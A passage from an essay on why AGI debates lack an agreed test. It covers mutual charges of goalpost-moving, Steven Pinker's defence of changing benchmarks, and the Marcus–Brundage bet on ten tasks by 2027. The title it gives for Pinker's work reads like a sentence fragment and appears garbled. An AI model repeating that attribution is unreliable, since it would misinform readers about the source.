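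The lack of an agreed test also explains why each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Chen and colleagues complain that whenever models succeed at something, critics predict they will fail at the next step, and that some standards for AGI would exclude nearly every human. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that enthusiasts have weakened a demanding idea of AGI until existing products satisfied it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, defends changing the tests. He argues that scientists develop more sensitive instruments as they learn more, rather than settling an empirical question with one fixed benchmark. He also considers the concept of general intelligence meaningless, apart from the psychologists' general factor.

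Pinker's defence is sound when a new test measures an ability that critics had already named or that ordinary people have, but it is less convincing when the test is simply harder. The surest way to avoid the dispute is to fix the test in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did at the end of 2024 when they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage, who thought it would, staked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000. At those odds, he would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

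Ordinary people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game. Others call for skilled work, such as writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Models can now do at least one of the ten, translating written proofs into a form a computer can check, and ARC-AGI-3 suggests that they are close on simple video games. But three of the tasks are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay and make a Nobel-calibre discovery. An AI that failed these three but did the other seven perfectly would be one short of the eight required, so Marcus could win his bet even if AI became more capable than almost any person.
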